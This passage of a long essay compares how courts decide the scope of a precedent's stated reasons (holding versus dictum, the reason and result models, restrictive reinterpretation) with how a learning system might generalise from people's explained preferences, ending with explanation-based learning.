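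In *Donoghue*, however, the neighbour principle seems to lie on Lord Atkin's path to the judgment. If it does, it binds in full, including in cases nobody had considered. A defender could reply that the Lords did not actually decide anything so broad. That may be right, but the test then depends mostly on what counts as "actually decided", and people who disagree about the holding will disagree about that too. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt objected that Stearns and Abramowicz treat every proposition as either a holding or a dictum, when some may fall in between.

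Tyler calls the fourth test the *adjudicative model*. Under this model, a holding is any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case, even if the ruling made no difference. State courts in Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota use it, as does the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Tyler illustrates it with *National Labor Relations Board v Noel Canning* (2014), which concerned appointments that the president made while the Senate was away. The Supreme Court ruled that presidents may make such appointments during breaks within a session, and may fill posts that were already vacant. It then ruled that a three-day break was too short. The first two rulings favoured the president, who lost, so they weren't necessary to the outcome. They are still holdings under the adjudicative model, because the court had to consider both issues and either could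 have decided the case.

Lord Atkin described the sole question in *Donoghue* as whether a manufacturer owes a duty to the consumer of a drink that nobody could inspect. An express answer to that question is a rule about manufacturers. If he had described the issue as what makes anyone liable for carelessness, the neighbour principle might have been a holding under the same model. Judges can therefore widen their authority by framing the issue broadly. Tyler acknowledges that the model gives them an incentive to do this, which may lower the quality of decisions and increase the influence of judges with unusual views.

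Tyler also found that after the Ninth Circuit adopted the model, the court became more likely to follow its own precedents when the parties disputed whether something was a holding or a dictum. This is some evidence that a clearer definition makes courts more consistent, but consistent application can spread a bad rule faster.

### Holdings as a matter of degree

In *The Holding-Dictum Spectrum*, Michaels (2017) drops the strict division between holding and dictum for statements that cover the case at hand. In his example, a court bars the owner of a Great Dane called Slobber from playing fetch with the dog in a park after it ran through a family's picnic. The court explains that a dog playing fetch is off its leash, and declares that dogs are not allowed in the park. Its opinion supports rules about Slobber, Great Danes, large dogs playing fetch, any dog playing fetch, any dog off its leash,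 and all dogs. Michaels proposes that the broader the rule, the less strongly it binds later courts.

A later court then hears a complaint about a guide dog. The words "dogs are not allowed" apply, but they have little weight because they are so broad. The guide dog is on a leash and lets a blind person enjoy the park, so the court can make an exception without reducing the precedent to a ruling about one Great Dane. In the terms used for the pharmacist example, Michaels keeps the reason's wide scope but reduces its weight in cases far from the original.

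This describes what judges often do, but a statement's breadth is a crude guide to its weight. On Michaels's view, "no cats" would be pure dictum with no binding force, because no cat was before the court. "No pets" would have some force against cats, since Slobber was a pet. But "no cats" is better evidence of what the court intended for cats, because a judge who wrote it must have been thinking about cats, and a judge who wrote "pets" may only have wanted another word for dogs.

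In *The Scope of Precedent*, Kozel (2014) doubts that the labels "holding" and "dictum" settle how far a precedent reaches. The US Supreme Court says it may freely disregard its own dicta, but it often defers to large parts of earlier opinions that weren't needed to resolve the dispute, such as the detailed warnings that police must give to suspects. Kozel argues that we need to ask why holdings deserve deference and dicta do not. The answer depends on what we think courts are for. People who want the Supreme Court to manage the lower courts have a reason to read its opinions broadly, while those who want strict limits on lawmaking by judges have a reason to read them narrowly. This diagnosis is persuasive, but it means that judges with different views of their job can't agree on a precedent's scope just by reading it carefully.

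Capps, in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (2026), argues that precedents have effects even in cases outside their holdings. He proposes that a judge who respects a precedent should treat its holding as true while deciding the new case, and adjust every other belief accordingly. He illustrates this with *Bivens* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court held that people can sue federal officers directly under the Fourth Amendment for unconstitutional searches. Suppose a judge must then decide whether people can also sue under the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. Before *Bivens*, the judge assigned these probabilities:

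- both amendments allow such claims: 0.10
- only the Fourth does: 0.05
- only the Third does: 0.05
- neither does: 0.80

Before *Bivens*, the probability that the Third Amendment allows claims is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. *Bivens* rules out the last two possibilities. The remaining two must add up to 1 and keep their 2-to-1 ratio, so the probability for the Third Amendment rises to 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.67. The judge should now allow the claim, even though the holding in *Bivens* was not about soldiers.

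The size of the change depends on the judge's earlier beliefs. This judge thought the best argument for claims under one amendment would apply to all of them. A judge who considered the two questions unrelated would still have a probability of 0.15 after *Bivens* and would dismiss the claim. Capps accepts this, and thinks it explains why judges of different political views can disagree in good faith about how far a precedent extends. The main lesson of his theory for a learner is that the same stated reason can justify different extensions, depending on what else the learner believes.

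### How often judges reject a dictum

*Dicta, Schmicta* (Klein and Devins, 2013) found that lower courts in the United States rarely use the distinction between holding and dictum to avoid following a higher court, even though the line between the two is unclear. Klein and Devins searched Westlaw for cases from 2008 to 2010 that mentioned the distinction, and coded whether the court had used it to refuse to follow a higher court's statement. Of about 700,000 cases, nearly 14,000 mentioned the distinction, and courts used it to refuse in only about 220, or fewer than 1 in 3,000 of all cases. The rate was about 1 in 2,000 in federal district courts, and about 1 in 4,000 in both federal appeals courts and state courts.

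These figures do not measure the share of dicta that lower courts follow, because most of the 700,000 cases probably gave the judge no dictum to reject. The 14,000 cases that mention the distinction are a more informative comparison, and only about 1.6% of them contained a refusal. Judges can also avoid a dictum they dislike by quietly ignoring it or saying that the new case is different, and neither would be counted as a refusal. Even so, judges mention the distinction far more often than they use it to reject a dictum.

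Judges can also be penalized for relying on the distinction between holdings and dicta. In *Dicta About Dicta* (2006), Pierre Leval describes a judge who declined to follow an appeals court's dictum about extradition, on the ordinary ground that dicta are not binding, and was rebuked by the appeals court.

Devins and Klein, in *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?* (2017), looked for a wider range of resistance over a longer period. They drew 200 federal district court cases at random from every tenth year between 1932 and 2012, and used a commercial citation service's labels to classify how judges treated precedents. They left out neutral citations and compared the precedents followed with those distinguished, limited, questioned or criticized. Until 1972, district judges resisted a substantial proportion of the precedents from higher courts. From 1982 they became much more likely to follow the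 ones they cited.

Distinguishing accounted for 100 of the 116 instances in which district judges resisted a precedent from their own appeals court. Some of these may have been uncontroversial, since a judge who distinguishes an obviously irrelevant case isn't defying the higher court. Devins and Klein suggest several causes for the decline, including online legal research, heavier caseloads and greater reliance on law clerks. If they are right, judges read higher courts broadly partly because they are short of time, and not only because of a considered view about how far reasons should extend.

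### Limiting a ruling in advance and afterwards

A court can try to limit how far a reason applies when it states that reason. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the US Supreme Court stopped a recount of presidential votes in Florida because officials had no uniform standard for judging voters' intent and might treat similar ballots differently. The majority added that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances" because equal protection in elections raises many complexities.

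The reason is general, though. If a state may not count similar ballots differently in a presidential recount, it is natural to ask why it may do so in any other election. On Schauer's account of giving reasons, the majority was obliged to explain the difference, not merely say that there might be one. A federal appeals court did extend the reason in *Hunter v. Hamilton County Board of Elections* (2011), a dispute over provisional ballots in the election of an Ohio juvenile court judge. The limiting sentence allowed later judges to stop extending the reason but provided no test for where to stop.

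Later courts can also restrict a ruling that was written without a limit. Richard Re, an American legal scholar, calls this *narrowing* and distinguishes it from distinguishing in *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (2014). Judges distinguish a precedent when they believe that, on its best reading, it does not cover the new case. They narrow it when they decline to apply it despite believing that its best reading does cover the case. In Michaels's example, a court bans all vehicles from a park after a case about a car. A later court may accept that a wheelchair is a vehicle and still make an exception for mobility aids.

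Re argues that even lower courts may legitimately narrow a higher court's precedent, as long as their reading of it is reasonable. This lets them avoid results the higher court probably never considered. The risk is that lower courts will call a reading reasonable to hide their disagreement with the precedent. The wheelchair exception is easy to defend because whoever banned vehicles was presumably worried about noise, fumes or collisions, and a wheelchair causes little of any of them. When a later judge can't explain an exception by the earlier court's purposes, narrowing is much harder to distinguish from disobedience.

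### How general a holding can be, and orders with few reasons

The US Supreme Court returned to levels of generality in *Andrew v. White* (January 2025), which Hoffstadt cites as an example of how hard it can be to tell holding from dictum. An Oklahoma jury had convicted Brenda Andrew of murdering her husband and sentenced her to death, after prosecutors presented extensive evidence about her sex life and her failings as a wife and mother. Federal courts can overturn a state conviction on this kind of claim only if the state court unreasonably applied law clearly established by the Supreme Court, and only that Court's holdings count as clearly established law.

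Andrew relied on *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), in which the Supreme Court lifted a ban on evidence about how a murder affected the victim's family. The Court explained then that the constitutional guarantee of due process would still protect a defendant if prejudicial evidence made the whole trial unfair. The appeals court did not accept that explanation as a holding Andrew could rely on. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the protection had been indispensable to its reasons for lifting the ban. It added that a general principle can be a holding, and that courts need not limit it to the facts of the case that produced it. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether Andrew's trial had been unfair. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissented and read *Payne* more narrowly.

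*Andrew* supports the idea that a reason can bind at the level of generality at which the court relied on it. This is a sensible compromise between the top and bottom of Stone's ladder, but it requires an opinion that reveals what the court relied on, and the Supreme Court's interim orders, which apply while a case continues, often contain little or no reasoning.

In *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025), the court allowed the president to remove three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission while their lawsuit continued. It said that an earlier interim order, about officials at two other agencies, controlled the result. According to the court, such orders do not settle the underlying legal question, but they should inform how judges use their discretion in "like cases". Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the earlier order had contained very little explanation.

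A month later, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the court allowed the government to keep withholding research grants that a district judge had ordered it to restore. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote separately to criticize the judge for not following a brief interim order from April about education grants. Gorsuch argued that lower courts must respect the reasoning in such orders, even though they are provisional.

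Lower courts must follow an order in like cases, but this is difficult when the order gives few reasons for its result. A lower court is then in much the same position as a preference model that has a recorded choice and no stated reason. The April order did contain some reasoning, so Justice Gorsuch's complaint is stronger than it would have been for an order with none.

### Rules made from one vivid case

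Frederick Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) challenges the traditional view among common law judges that making rules while deciding real disputes is an advantage. Sherwin's *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006) sets out his argument and answers it. A judge who has spent weeks on one dispute will remember its details easily, and may therefore overestimate how typical it is of the cases the new rule will govern. The judge also wants to do justice to the people in the courtroom. Both tendencies favour a rule that suits the present case but works badly in others.

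Later cases may not correct the mistake. Parties tend to settle when the law is clear, even if it is clearly bad, so a poor rule can go unchallenged in the cases where it obviously applies. The cases that do reach court are unusual. Suppose a rule gives the right answer 99% of the time. Judges will mostly see the other 1%, and they may conclude that a good rule needs changing. Schauer recommended that courts decide the first cases narrowly and wait to announce a general rule until they have seen a wider range of cases.

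Sherwin accepts most of this, including the advice to decide narrowly, but argues that traditional legal methods already provide some protection. Judges who feel bound by precedent have to study earlier opinions, and judges who reason by analogy have to compare the facts of several disputes. Both habits bring other cases to mind when the current one might otherwise dominate the judge's thinking. Neither Schauer nor Sherwin offers data, so we don't know how large the bias is or how much of it these habits remove. The earlier cases reached court through the same unrepresentative process, so they may broaden the judge's view without making it accurate.

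The same bias could affect someone who explains a preference. A person who has just read about a user vomiting blood might say that good medical answers tell people to call 111, and mean it more broadly than they would after reading ten questions about hay fever. Sherwin's remedy is easy to copy here, because a developer can show the person a representative set of contrasting questions before recording the reason.

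### Where the comparison with judges breaks down

Judges write for later readers, and Lord Atkin worded his sentence about manufacturers carefully enough for the Privy Council to adopt it almost unchanged. But someone who types "because it tells the user to ask a pharmacist" into a comment box has probably spent only a few seconds on it. A lawyer who read that clause as closely as lawyers read "necessary" or "vehicle" would find distinctions the writer never made.

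Judges also have authority over other people. A lower court has to follow a holding even if it thinks the holding is mistaken, partly because litigants need to know the law and can complain if courts treat them differently. This is why a court can't easily restrict a reason to one case just by announcing a limit, as the Supreme Court did in *Bush v. Gore*. A person who says "I only mean this question" is usually entitled to that limit without defending it, at least where only their own preferences are at stake. Lower courts rarely reject dicta, but this may reflect hierarchy and workload, so it doesn't justify reading an annotator's reasons broadly.

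Courts and learners differ most in how they treat dicta. Courts discount remarks about cases that are not before them because a judge's power comes from deciding an actual dispute, and because nobody has argued the other side. Neither reason applies to a learner inferring what a person meant. Suppose the person adds, "I'd say the same about warfarin, but not if someone was vomiting blood." Both halves of that sentence would be dicta in a judicial opinion, but they give the learner direct evidence of the reason's scope, which is more useful than anything it could infer from the word "pharmacist".

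## Formal models of what a stated reason adds to a decision

If Lord Atkin had ruled that May Donoghue could sue but had given no reasons, later courts would still have learned that anyone with a stronger claim than hers ought to win too. To see what his reasons added, we need to compare which later cases a decision controls with and without its stated reason. Formal models of precedent let us do this, at least for cases simple enough to write down as lists of facts.

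The lists come from HYPO and CATO, two computer programs that represented trade secret disputes. CATO taught law students to argue from past cases. John Horty, whose theory of defaults was discussed earlier, used similar lists to build the *reason model* of precedent, which develops an idea from the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. He also formalized a simpler rival, the *result model*, which is close to Goodhart's view that the material facts and the outcome bind later courts. In *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, Mullins (2026) asks whether the two models still differ once we account for how judges actually treat precedents.

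### What each model requires

A *factor* is a fact that favours one side of a dispute. Both models describe a decided case by its outcome, the factors that favoured the winner (F) and the factors against the winner (A). The reason model also uses the stated reason (R), a subset of F that can be a single factor or all of F.

The reason model turns each decision into a ranking of reasons. The stated reason, R, outranks every set of factors drawn from A, the opposing factors present in that case. So does any larger set of the winner's factors that includes R. A later court may decide as it likes, as long as its decision and reason don't reverse a ranking that an earlier decision established.

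Now take a new case, in which the factors F′ favour the side that won before and the factors A′ oppose it. With ⊆ meaning "is contained in", a single precedent has these effects:

- **Reason model:** the same side must win if R ⊆ F′ and A′ ⊆ A.
- **Result model:** the same side must win if F ⊆ F′ and A′ ⊆ A.

In the reason model, the earlier decision binds a court when R is present again and the new case contains no opposing factor that the old one lacked. Any reason the court could then give for the other side is one that the earlier decision ranked below R, so ruling for that side would contradict the ranking. R plays no role in the result model, where the earlier decision binds a court only when the new case is at least as strong for the winner as the old one, with every favourable factor still there and no new opposing ones.

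### The assistance dog

In Mullins's example, an airline refuses to let a passenger bring a dog on board, and the passenger sues for discrimination. Two factors favour the passenger: the dog is an assistance animal, and it is on a leash. The hygiene risk the dog poses favours the airline. The court finds for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal. Then a similar dispute arises over an assistance dog that poses the same risk but is not on a leash.

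Under the reason model, the second passenger must win. The first court ranked "assistance animal" above the hygiene risk, and the airline has nothing new to cite. Under the result model, the second court is free to decide either way, because the new case lacks the leash and is therefore weaker for the passenger. The stated reason accounts for the whole difference. The table shows how the two models treat some other new cases, with the first dog decision as the only precedent:

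| New case | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance dog on a leash, same risk | Passenger must win | Passenger must win |
| Assistance dog off the leash, same risk | Passenger must win | Either side may win |
| Pet dog on a leash, same risk | Either side may win | Either side may win |
| Assistance dog off the leash, same risk, and the passenger gave no advance notice | Either side may win, but the airline can't win on the risk alone | Either side may win |

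Under the reason model, the first court's silence about the leash implies that being an assistance animal would have been enough by itself to outweigh the hygiene risk. That is a strong inference, and it is fairer to make about a judge, who could have mentioned the leash, than about someone typing a quick comment.

### Citing more factors binds fewer cases

A longer reason is harder to satisfy. Suppose five factors can matter in disputes about animals on planes. Three favour the passenger (assistance animal, leash, a separate ticket for the animal) and two favour the airline (hygiene risk, no advance notice). These factors can occur in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If the first court's reason was "assistance animal", its decision settles 8 of the 32. If the reason was "assistance animal on a leash", it settles only 4. Each extra factor in the reason halves the number of combinations settled, but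 some combinations may occur more often than others. If nearly all assistance animals travel on leashes, the longer reason would make little difference in practice.

Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, point out that a court that doubts whether one factor is strong enough by itself can deliberately cite others alongside it, and so constrain later courts less.

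The four scopes of "ask a pharmacist" work in the same way if we treat the choice between the two ibuprofen answers as a dispute. Four factors might favour the second answer: it included a referral, the question was medical, the question concerned a drug interaction, and the user took blood pressure tablets. A reason that cites only the referral covers all four original questions. Adding "medical" excludes the tenancy agreement, adding "drug interaction" excludes the user who is vomiting blood, and adding the blood pressure tablets excludes the user on warfarin.

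Dancy would probably call the last three facts enablers, because the referral is worth having only if they hold, but they are not further merits of the answer. The reason model has no separate category for enablers, so whoever describes the case must list them as factors or leave them out.

### A rule with exceptions

The person cited only the referral, so the reason model gives the reason its widest scope, but it still allows exceptions. If a user is vomiting blood, and one answer refers them to a pharmacist while the other tells them to call 111, the second answer has a merit that was absent from the original comparison. A learner may prefer the second answer without contradicting the person if the learner's reason includes the advice to call 111.

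This is the formal counterpart of distinguishing. Mullins illustrates it with an earlier case about a pet crocodile on a leash or in a cage. The airline won that case because the crocodile was a safety or hygiene risk, so the decision ranked the risk above the leash. The court in the first dog case therefore couldn't use the leash as its reason to find for the passenger, but it could use the dog's status as an assistance animal, a factor absent from the crocodile case. The crocodile decision still stands, and later courts also know that assistance status outranks the risk.

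The stated reason thus works as a *defeasible rule*, which holds unless something defeats it, like the defaults discussed earlier. Horty and Bench-Capon see this as a way to reconcile the reason model with the traditional idea that precedents contain rules. "If the dog is an assistance animal, the passenger wins" is such a rule, and only a new opposing factor can allow an exception to it.

However, the new factor only permits an exception. In the earlier list of defaults, somebody had already given calling 111 priority over asking a pharmacist. The ibuprofen comparison alone allows a learner to prefer the 111 answer, but doesn't establish that it should. Establishing that takes medical knowledge or another judgment.

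### How the reason can disappear

A later court sometimes changes a precedent's reason by adding other facts from the earlier case that favoured the winning side, so that the reason applies to fewer new cases. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation*. For example, the English doctrine of common employment once made workers, not their employers, liable for injuries they caused to fellow workers. In 1939 the House of Lords avoided applying the doctrine by reading the earlier cases as limited to workers engaged in the same activity. Restrictive reinterpretation resembles Re's narrowing, except that Mullins assumes the original reason was clear.

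A court can use this method to rule against the owner of the unleashed assistance dog. It announces that the first passenger really won because the dog was an assistance animal *and* on a leash. This narrower reason doesn't apply to the new case, so the airline may win.

Mullins proves that if courts may do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. Informally, the proof goes like this:

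1. A reinterpreted reason must stay within F, because a reason can cite only facts that were present and favoured the winner.
2. Adding facts to a reason removes rankings and never creates new ones. If the precedents were consistent before, they are consistent afterwards.
3. A court can keep adding facts until R contains everything in F. The reason model's condition, R ⊆ F′ and A′ ⊆ A, then becomes F ⊆ F′ and A′ ⊆ A, which is the result model's condition.
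4. A collection of precedents forces an outcome only if at least one of them does so individually. So once courts have expanded every reason in this way, the two models agree about every new case.

A learner could do the same with the ibuprofen comparison. If it is allowed to add any other merit of the preferred answer to the stated reason, it can infer that the person wanted a referral to a pharmacist *in bullet points*. It would then give an unformatted answer about warfarin no credit for its referral. A learner with this freedom can always avoid over-generalizing, but the explanation no longer constrains it any more than the choice alone would.

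### Is this distinguishing or overruling?

Lamond and several other legal theorists treat restrictive reinterpretation as one way of distinguishing a precedent. According to Mullins, Horty calls it "negative distinguishing", because the court relies on something missing from the new case, and argues that it amounts to overruling the precedent by implication. Ordinary distinguishing adds to the ranking that earlier courts have built, whereas negative distinguishing deletes part of it. After the court adds the leash to the first dog decision, we still know that an assistance animal on a leash outranks the hygiene risk, but we no longer know that being an assistance animal is enough to outrank it.

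Mullins agrees that this is a kind of overruling, but a constrained one. Overruling the dog decision outright would remove it completely, while a court that reinterprets it has to keep the outcome and can't invent facts, so an assistance dog on a leash with the same hygiene risk must still be allowed to fly. Reinterpretation also needs a special justification, because rewriting the reason takes away from the earlier court's authority. Distinguishing on new facts doesn't, since the earlier court had authority only over the facts before it. Mullins suggests that reinterpretation may belong only in courts that can also overrule.

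He also argues that the original reason matters even where courts can rewrite it. On the result model, the first dog decision has no bearing on the unleashed dog, so a court could ignore it. On the reason model, the court has to follow, distinguish, or openly reinterpret the decision.

### Making the reason harder to rewrite

Mullins proposes a further constraint based on other cases. Suppose a court has also decided a third dispute, about an assistance dog that had a separate ticket but no leash and posed the same hygiene risk. The passenger won, again because the dog was an assistance animal. Mullins counts two cases as related if they have the same stated reason and share at least one opposing factor. A court that expands the reason in one related case must expand it the same way in all of them. It can't add the leash, because the dog in the third dispute had none, and it can't add the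 ticket, because the first passenger didn't buy one. As related cases accumulate, they share fewer facts, so the reason becomes harder to narrow.

This definition of related cases is deliberately simple, and Mullins doesn't think the constraint should be a strict rule. If it were, a reason would bind courts beyond the facts of the cases that used it, which he thinks conflicts with the idea that courts need only treat precedents as correctly decided on their facts. He prefers to treat the constraint as a demand for coherence. A court may reinterpret one decision without reinterpreting a related one, but it will struggle to justify this and will look opportunistic.

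His defence therefore concedes the formal point. A stated reason constrains courts with unlimited power to reinterpret it only because they have to explain themselves to others. A learning algorithm doesn't have to defend its reading to colleagues or litigants, so a developer who relied on Mullins's constraint would have to make it strict. The training data would also need variety, as it does for exposing spurious features. For example, if two comparisons shared the reason "it tells the user to ask a pharmacist" but only one of the preferred answers had bullet points, the learner couldn't treat bullet points as part of the reason.

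### Missing facts and matters of degree

The airline example depends on treating the missing leash as a mere absence, but an unleashed dog on a plane seems to count in the airline's favour. If "not on a leash" is a factor for the airline, the new case contains an opposing factor that the first one lacked, and the reason model also leaves the court free. Mullins finds this description attractive here but denies that it works for every missing fact. In a trade secrets dispute, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, but it doesn't follow that having bribed nobody helps the defendant.

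This can seem paradoxical, since whatever hurts the plaintiff's case should help the defendant's. Broughton (2025), in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, suggests separating the strength of a side's reasons from its chances of winning. News that there was no bribery makes the defendant more likely to win, but it doesn't give the court a reason to rule for the defendant. Similarly, an answer without bullet points may be less likely to win a comparison, but its lack of bullet points isn't necessarily a merit of the other answer.

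If the absence of any favourable fact counted for the other side, a new case that lacked one of the precedent's favourable facts would contain a new opposing factor. Courts could distinguish the precedent in all such cases, and the two models would again coincide. A record may also omit a fact that was present, so if it doesn't mention a leash, a reader can't safely conclude that the dog was off it.

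Factors that come in degrees, which the literature calls *dimensions*, cause a similar collapse. Suppose the first assistance dog was on a one-metre leash, and the next is on a two-metre leash. The airline can now cite the fact that the leash is at least two metres long. This was false in the first case, so the court may treat it as a new opposing reason and distinguish the precedent, even though the first court's reason had nothing to do with leashes. Broughton traces the collapse to the fact that any change in a dimension that makes it less favourable to the plaintiff also makes it more favourable to the defendant, whereas the plaintiff can lose a simple factor without the defendant gaining a reason.

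Answer length is also a matter of degree. Suppose the person accepted a 200-word answer because it contained a referral, although a shorter answer was available. In the next pair, the answer with the referral has 210 words. A learner using the unmodified model could treat "at least 210 words long" as a new objection and ignore the referral, but the person who gave the original reason would not expect ten extra words to cancel it.

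Researchers have proposed several repairs. Adam Rigoni changed how the model represents dimensions. In *Modifying the reason model*, Horty (2021) instead strengthened the ranking that each decision creates, so that some apparently new reasons still count as outranked. In *A Formal Analysis of Some Factor- and Precedent-Based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken (2021) criticized both approaches and offered a less expressive alternative that is arguably easier to apply. All of these repairs need a way to determine when a change of degree is large enough to matter, or which changes to disregard, and the precedent's stated reason is often no help with either.

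### When earlier judgments conflict

The basic reason model assumes that the precedents are consistent, which is unrealistic for courts and more so for a dataset of preferences from many people. Once two rankings contradict each other, the collection remains inconsistent after every further decision, so a rule that requires consistency would forbid all new decisions. To avoid this, Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision may leave old contradictions in place but must not add any.

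Suppose one person prefers an answer with a referral and bullet points to a short answer, and gives the referral as the reason. Another person prefers a short answer that states the maximum dose to an answer with only a referral, and gives brevity as the reason. They disagree about whether a referral outranks brevity. A learner then has to choose between an answer with a referral and bullet points and a short answer that states the maximum dose. Under Canavotto's rule, it may choose the short answer because of its brevity and the dose together, but not because of brevity alone, because the first person's choice implies that a referral with bullet points outranks brevity and nobody has contradicted that. Likewise, it may choose the other answer because of the referral and bullet points together, but not because of the referral alone.

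Canavotto proves that this rule always permits at least one decision, however inconsistent the precedents are. She also shows how to check a decision efficiently by comparing only reasons that appear in actual cases. With 20 factors on each side, there are about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible pairs of opposing reasons, but with 500 precedents for each side, her method needs at most 1,500 comparisons. The rule keeps disagreement from spreading, but it doesn't determine who was right about the referral.

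### Teaching machines case by case

In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms as common law courts do, from people's decisions and the reasons they give. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a seminar report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), includes Canavotto's summary of this research, which the philosopher Eric Pacuit had joined. The norms build up piecemeal as different people respond to particular circumstances, so nobody has to write a complete code of conduct beforehand. One possible application is a robot childminder.

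Suppose a child asks the robot for permission to go to the park. The child's older sister is going and the weather is warm, but it is getting dark. The robot asks a parent, who agrees "because your sister is going". A week later, the child asks again on a cold evening. The sister is going and it is getting dark. Under the reason model, the robot must agree without asking the parent, unless the cold itself counts against the trip. If a thunderstorm is coming, that is a new factor against the trip, so the robot is free to refuse. It could also take this as a signal to ask the parent again. The answer would settle how a thunderstorm ranks against the sister's company, and the robot could use that ranking in future.

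The advantage of this design over a preference model trained only on the parents' choices is that people can inspect the ranking and trace each permission to a decision. Its weakness is that it may apply an offhand remark to every evening on which the same factors recur. For example, the parent who said "because your sister is going" may also have been relying on the warm weather.

Later work has tried to widen the method. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) defends a version with factors at several levels, against Trevor Bench-Capon's argument that the intermediate levels play no part in precedential constraint. In the pharmacist example, an intermediate factor might be "sends the user to someone who can find out the missing fact". A reason stated at that level would also favour an answer that sends a user on warfarin to the clinic that manages their treatment.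 *Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024), a thesis at TU Wien, works towards a version for AI in general, in which machines could acquire normative information automatically and people could verify it. According to WWTF, a Viennese research fund, the AXAIS project, led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, aims to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain.

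### Known factors, fixed directions and honest reasons

All these calculations start after someone has described the cases, and that description can determine the answer. Judges rarely refer to factors explicitly. Horty and Bench-Capon explain that the researchers who built CATO used legal treatises as well as judges' decisions to find the considerations that mattered in trade secrets law. An analyst may also record the same facts as one factor or as several. This brings back Stone's problem of choosing a level of generality. If the first dog's factor is "assistance animal", the decision doesn't settle a case about an untrained pet that calms its owner, but it may if the factor is "animal that the passenger needs".

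Each factor must also favour the same side in every case. Dancy's holism directly challenges this. Horty and Bench-Capon discuss an example of Henry Prakken's in which heat favours jogging, rain favours staying in, and heat and rain together favour jogging. They reply that "hot and wet" is a third factor that favours a side in its own right. This works, but someone must notice the combination and add it to the list, just as the additive score needed an extra term for urgent referrals. A learner whose list omits urgent referrals will favour the pharmacist answer even in an emergency, unless the rival answer offers something new, such as advice to call 111.

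Finally, the models treat the stated reason as the real one. Horty and Bench-Capon assume that each case has one plain rule, and set aside the difficulty of finding it in a real opinion. For a court, sincerity may matter little, because the published reason binds whether or not it persuaded the judge. But some people in Wu's experiment defended an answer they had rejected. If the model had been given their reasons, it would have ranked those reasons above everything in favour of the answer they chose, and a perfectly consistent learner would have repeated the mistake in every later case where the ranking applied.

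## Explanation-based learning: a rule from one explained example

The formal models of precedent take a judge's reason as given and derive its implications. A learner with enough background knowledge could instead try to prove why the judgment was right. If the proof doesn't rely on a particular fact about the case, the learner can extend the judgment to cases that differ only in that fact. In the 1980s, machine learning researchers called this *explanation-based learning* and hoped it would let a program learn a justified rule from a single example.

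Most learning programs of the time compared many examples and looked for features they had in common, so they needed some prior assumption about which features could matter. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, wanted to use deduction instead. Their learner needs four inputs:

- a *goal concept*, which defines what the learner has to recognize
- a *training example*, which is one case that fits the definition
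- a *domain theory*, which is the background knowledge from which the learner can prove why the example fits
- an *operationality criterion*, which lists the terms the learned rule may use

Without the last of these, the learner could return the definition it started with. For example, defining a cup as a stable, liftable, open vessel may be correct, but that definition won't help a vision system that can detect only handles, flat bottoms and hollows.

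In explanation-based learning, the learner first proves that an example fits the goal concept, then finds the weakest conditions under which the same proof would still work.

### A box on an end table

In one of the paper's examples, the learner has to recognize when it is safe to stack one object on another. Under the goal concept, x is safe to stack on y if y isn't fragile or x is lighter than y. The training example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, and the two objects have different owners. The rule may use only observable features like these and simple comparisons such as "less than".

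From its domain theory, the learner constructs this proof:

1. An object's weight is its volume times its density, so the box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.
2. End tables weigh 5 by default, so this table weighs 5.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table.
4. A lighter object is safe to stack on a heavier one, so the box is safe to stack on the table.

The proof uses the box's volume and density and the fact that the lower object is an end table. It never uses the colours or the owners, so the learner drops them. To find out which other volumes and densities would do, the learner works backwards from the conclusion and keeps only what each inference needs. It arrives at this rule:

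volume(x) × density(x) < 5 and y is an end table → x is safe to stack on y

This second step takes more than replacing particular things with variables. Mooney and Bennett, in *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer*, discuss a robot that goes from Room 1 to Room 2 and pushes a box back into Room 1. If the learner just replaces each room's name with a variable, it gets a plan in which the robot must always finish where it started. The robot's actions don't require this, and the correct generalization lets it push the box into any connected room. But if the robot's way of pushing works only from Room 2 to Room 1, the same substitution makes the plan too general.

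The stacking rule covers exactly the cases that the proof covers. It applies to a green box with a volume of 20 and a density of 0.2, because that box weighs 4. It doesn't apply to a box on a sturdy desk, although the goal concept would count that stack as safe, because the proof relied on the box being light, not on the table being strong.

Whether the rule is correct depends on the domain theory. If an end table weighs only 3, the learner will still approve stacking the box that weighs 4 on it. It will also approve stacking that box on a fragile glass end table, because being lighter is enough under the goal concept. The learner has a valid proof in both cases, so it has no basis for rejecting either.

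The learner's theory also determines how widely it generalizes. Mitchell and colleagues note that a theory with more general rules produces more general conclusions from the same example. Suppose one learner's theory contains only the rule that an answer about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets is better if it sends the user to a pharmacist. Another's contains the rule that, when an adviser lacks a fact that affects the user's health and the user can safely wait, it is better to refer the user to someone who can find out that fact. Given the same comparison and the same stated reason, both learners can prove that the person was right to prefer the longer ibuprofen answer. The first will extend the judgment only to other users with the same question. The second will also extend it to users on warfarin and give credit for a referral to the clinic that manages the warfarin, but it won't extend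 the judgment to the user who is vomiting blood.

### What one example can add

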